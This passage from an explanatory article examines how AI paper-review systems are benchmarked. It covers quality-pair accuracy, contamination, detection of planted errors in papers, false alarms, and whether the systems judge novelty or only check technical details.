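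The 94% for review scores comes from extremely easy pairs, because the researchers originally picked the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring papers from thousands. If these groups were the top and bottom 1%, which is probably less extreme than the real ones, a correlation of only 0.38 between comments and scores would be enough to reach 94%. With the same correlation, the system would get 62% of random pairs right.

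Contamination is also a serious risk. Nguyen and colleagues chose papers that were four or five years old to give citations time to build up, and the high groups contain some of the best-known papers from those years. A model that recognises a famous paper may find less to criticise in it.

### Planted errors

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the systems on errors at known locations. A language model inserted mistakes into papers from eight subjects, and a second model removed changes that looked like typos or weren't errors. The mistakes included altered formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and badly designed or misinterpreted experiments. A system got credit if one of its comments quoted the altered passage and correctly explained the error.

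| AI reviewer | Comments per paper | Correct quality pairs | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 83% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt | 3.7 | 80% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3, a commercial system | 7.4 | 80% | 26.5% |
| 'coarse with Grok-4.1-Fast | 6.4 | 66% | 12.8% |

The comments per paper come from the reviews of the conference papers. OpenAIReview, Reviewer3 and 'coarse are almost equal on the quality pairs, but OpenAIReview found more than twice as many errors as the other two. This is partly because it writes far more comments, while Reviewer3 and 'coarse comment only on what they identify as the main problems. A system can therefore tell good papers from bad ones about as well as OpenAIReview does while missing most of the specific mistakes in a paper.

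Planted errors avoid several problems with the other targets. Testers don't have to wait for citations, and the correct answer doesn't depend on which reviewers a paper got or how famous its authors are. Contamination is also less of a worry because the mistake is new, though a model that remembers the original paper might notice the change.

However, when Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be real, five ambiguous and two not errors, so some apparent misses may not be misses. On the other hand, a language model wrote the errors, and other language models may find them easier to spot than errors people make. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms. On OpenAIReview's public website, users voted down 283 comments, and an AI judge classed 109 of them as raising problems that didn't exist.

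Finding planted errors mainly tests checking. Reversing a sign in an equation makes a paper wrong but doesn't change whether its question was worth asking, so an AI reviewer could find every such error and still be unable to say which of two flawless papers mattered more. Errors in experimental design, such as mistaking an effect for a cause, are the closest to research taste, because a good judge should be able to spot them in a plan before anyone runs the experiment. OpenAIReview found 85% of the experimental errors but only 47% of the altered formulas, though these tests used finished papers that included the results.

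The systems' comments on the conference papers also suggest that they check papers for problems more than they judge their worth. Nguyen and colleagues sorted human and AI comments by subject. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues with the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about notation, mathematics, claims and experiments. This doesn't prove that the systems can't judge novelty, because they had been asked to find problems in a text. But a count of their comments mostly measures how many technical complaints they made.
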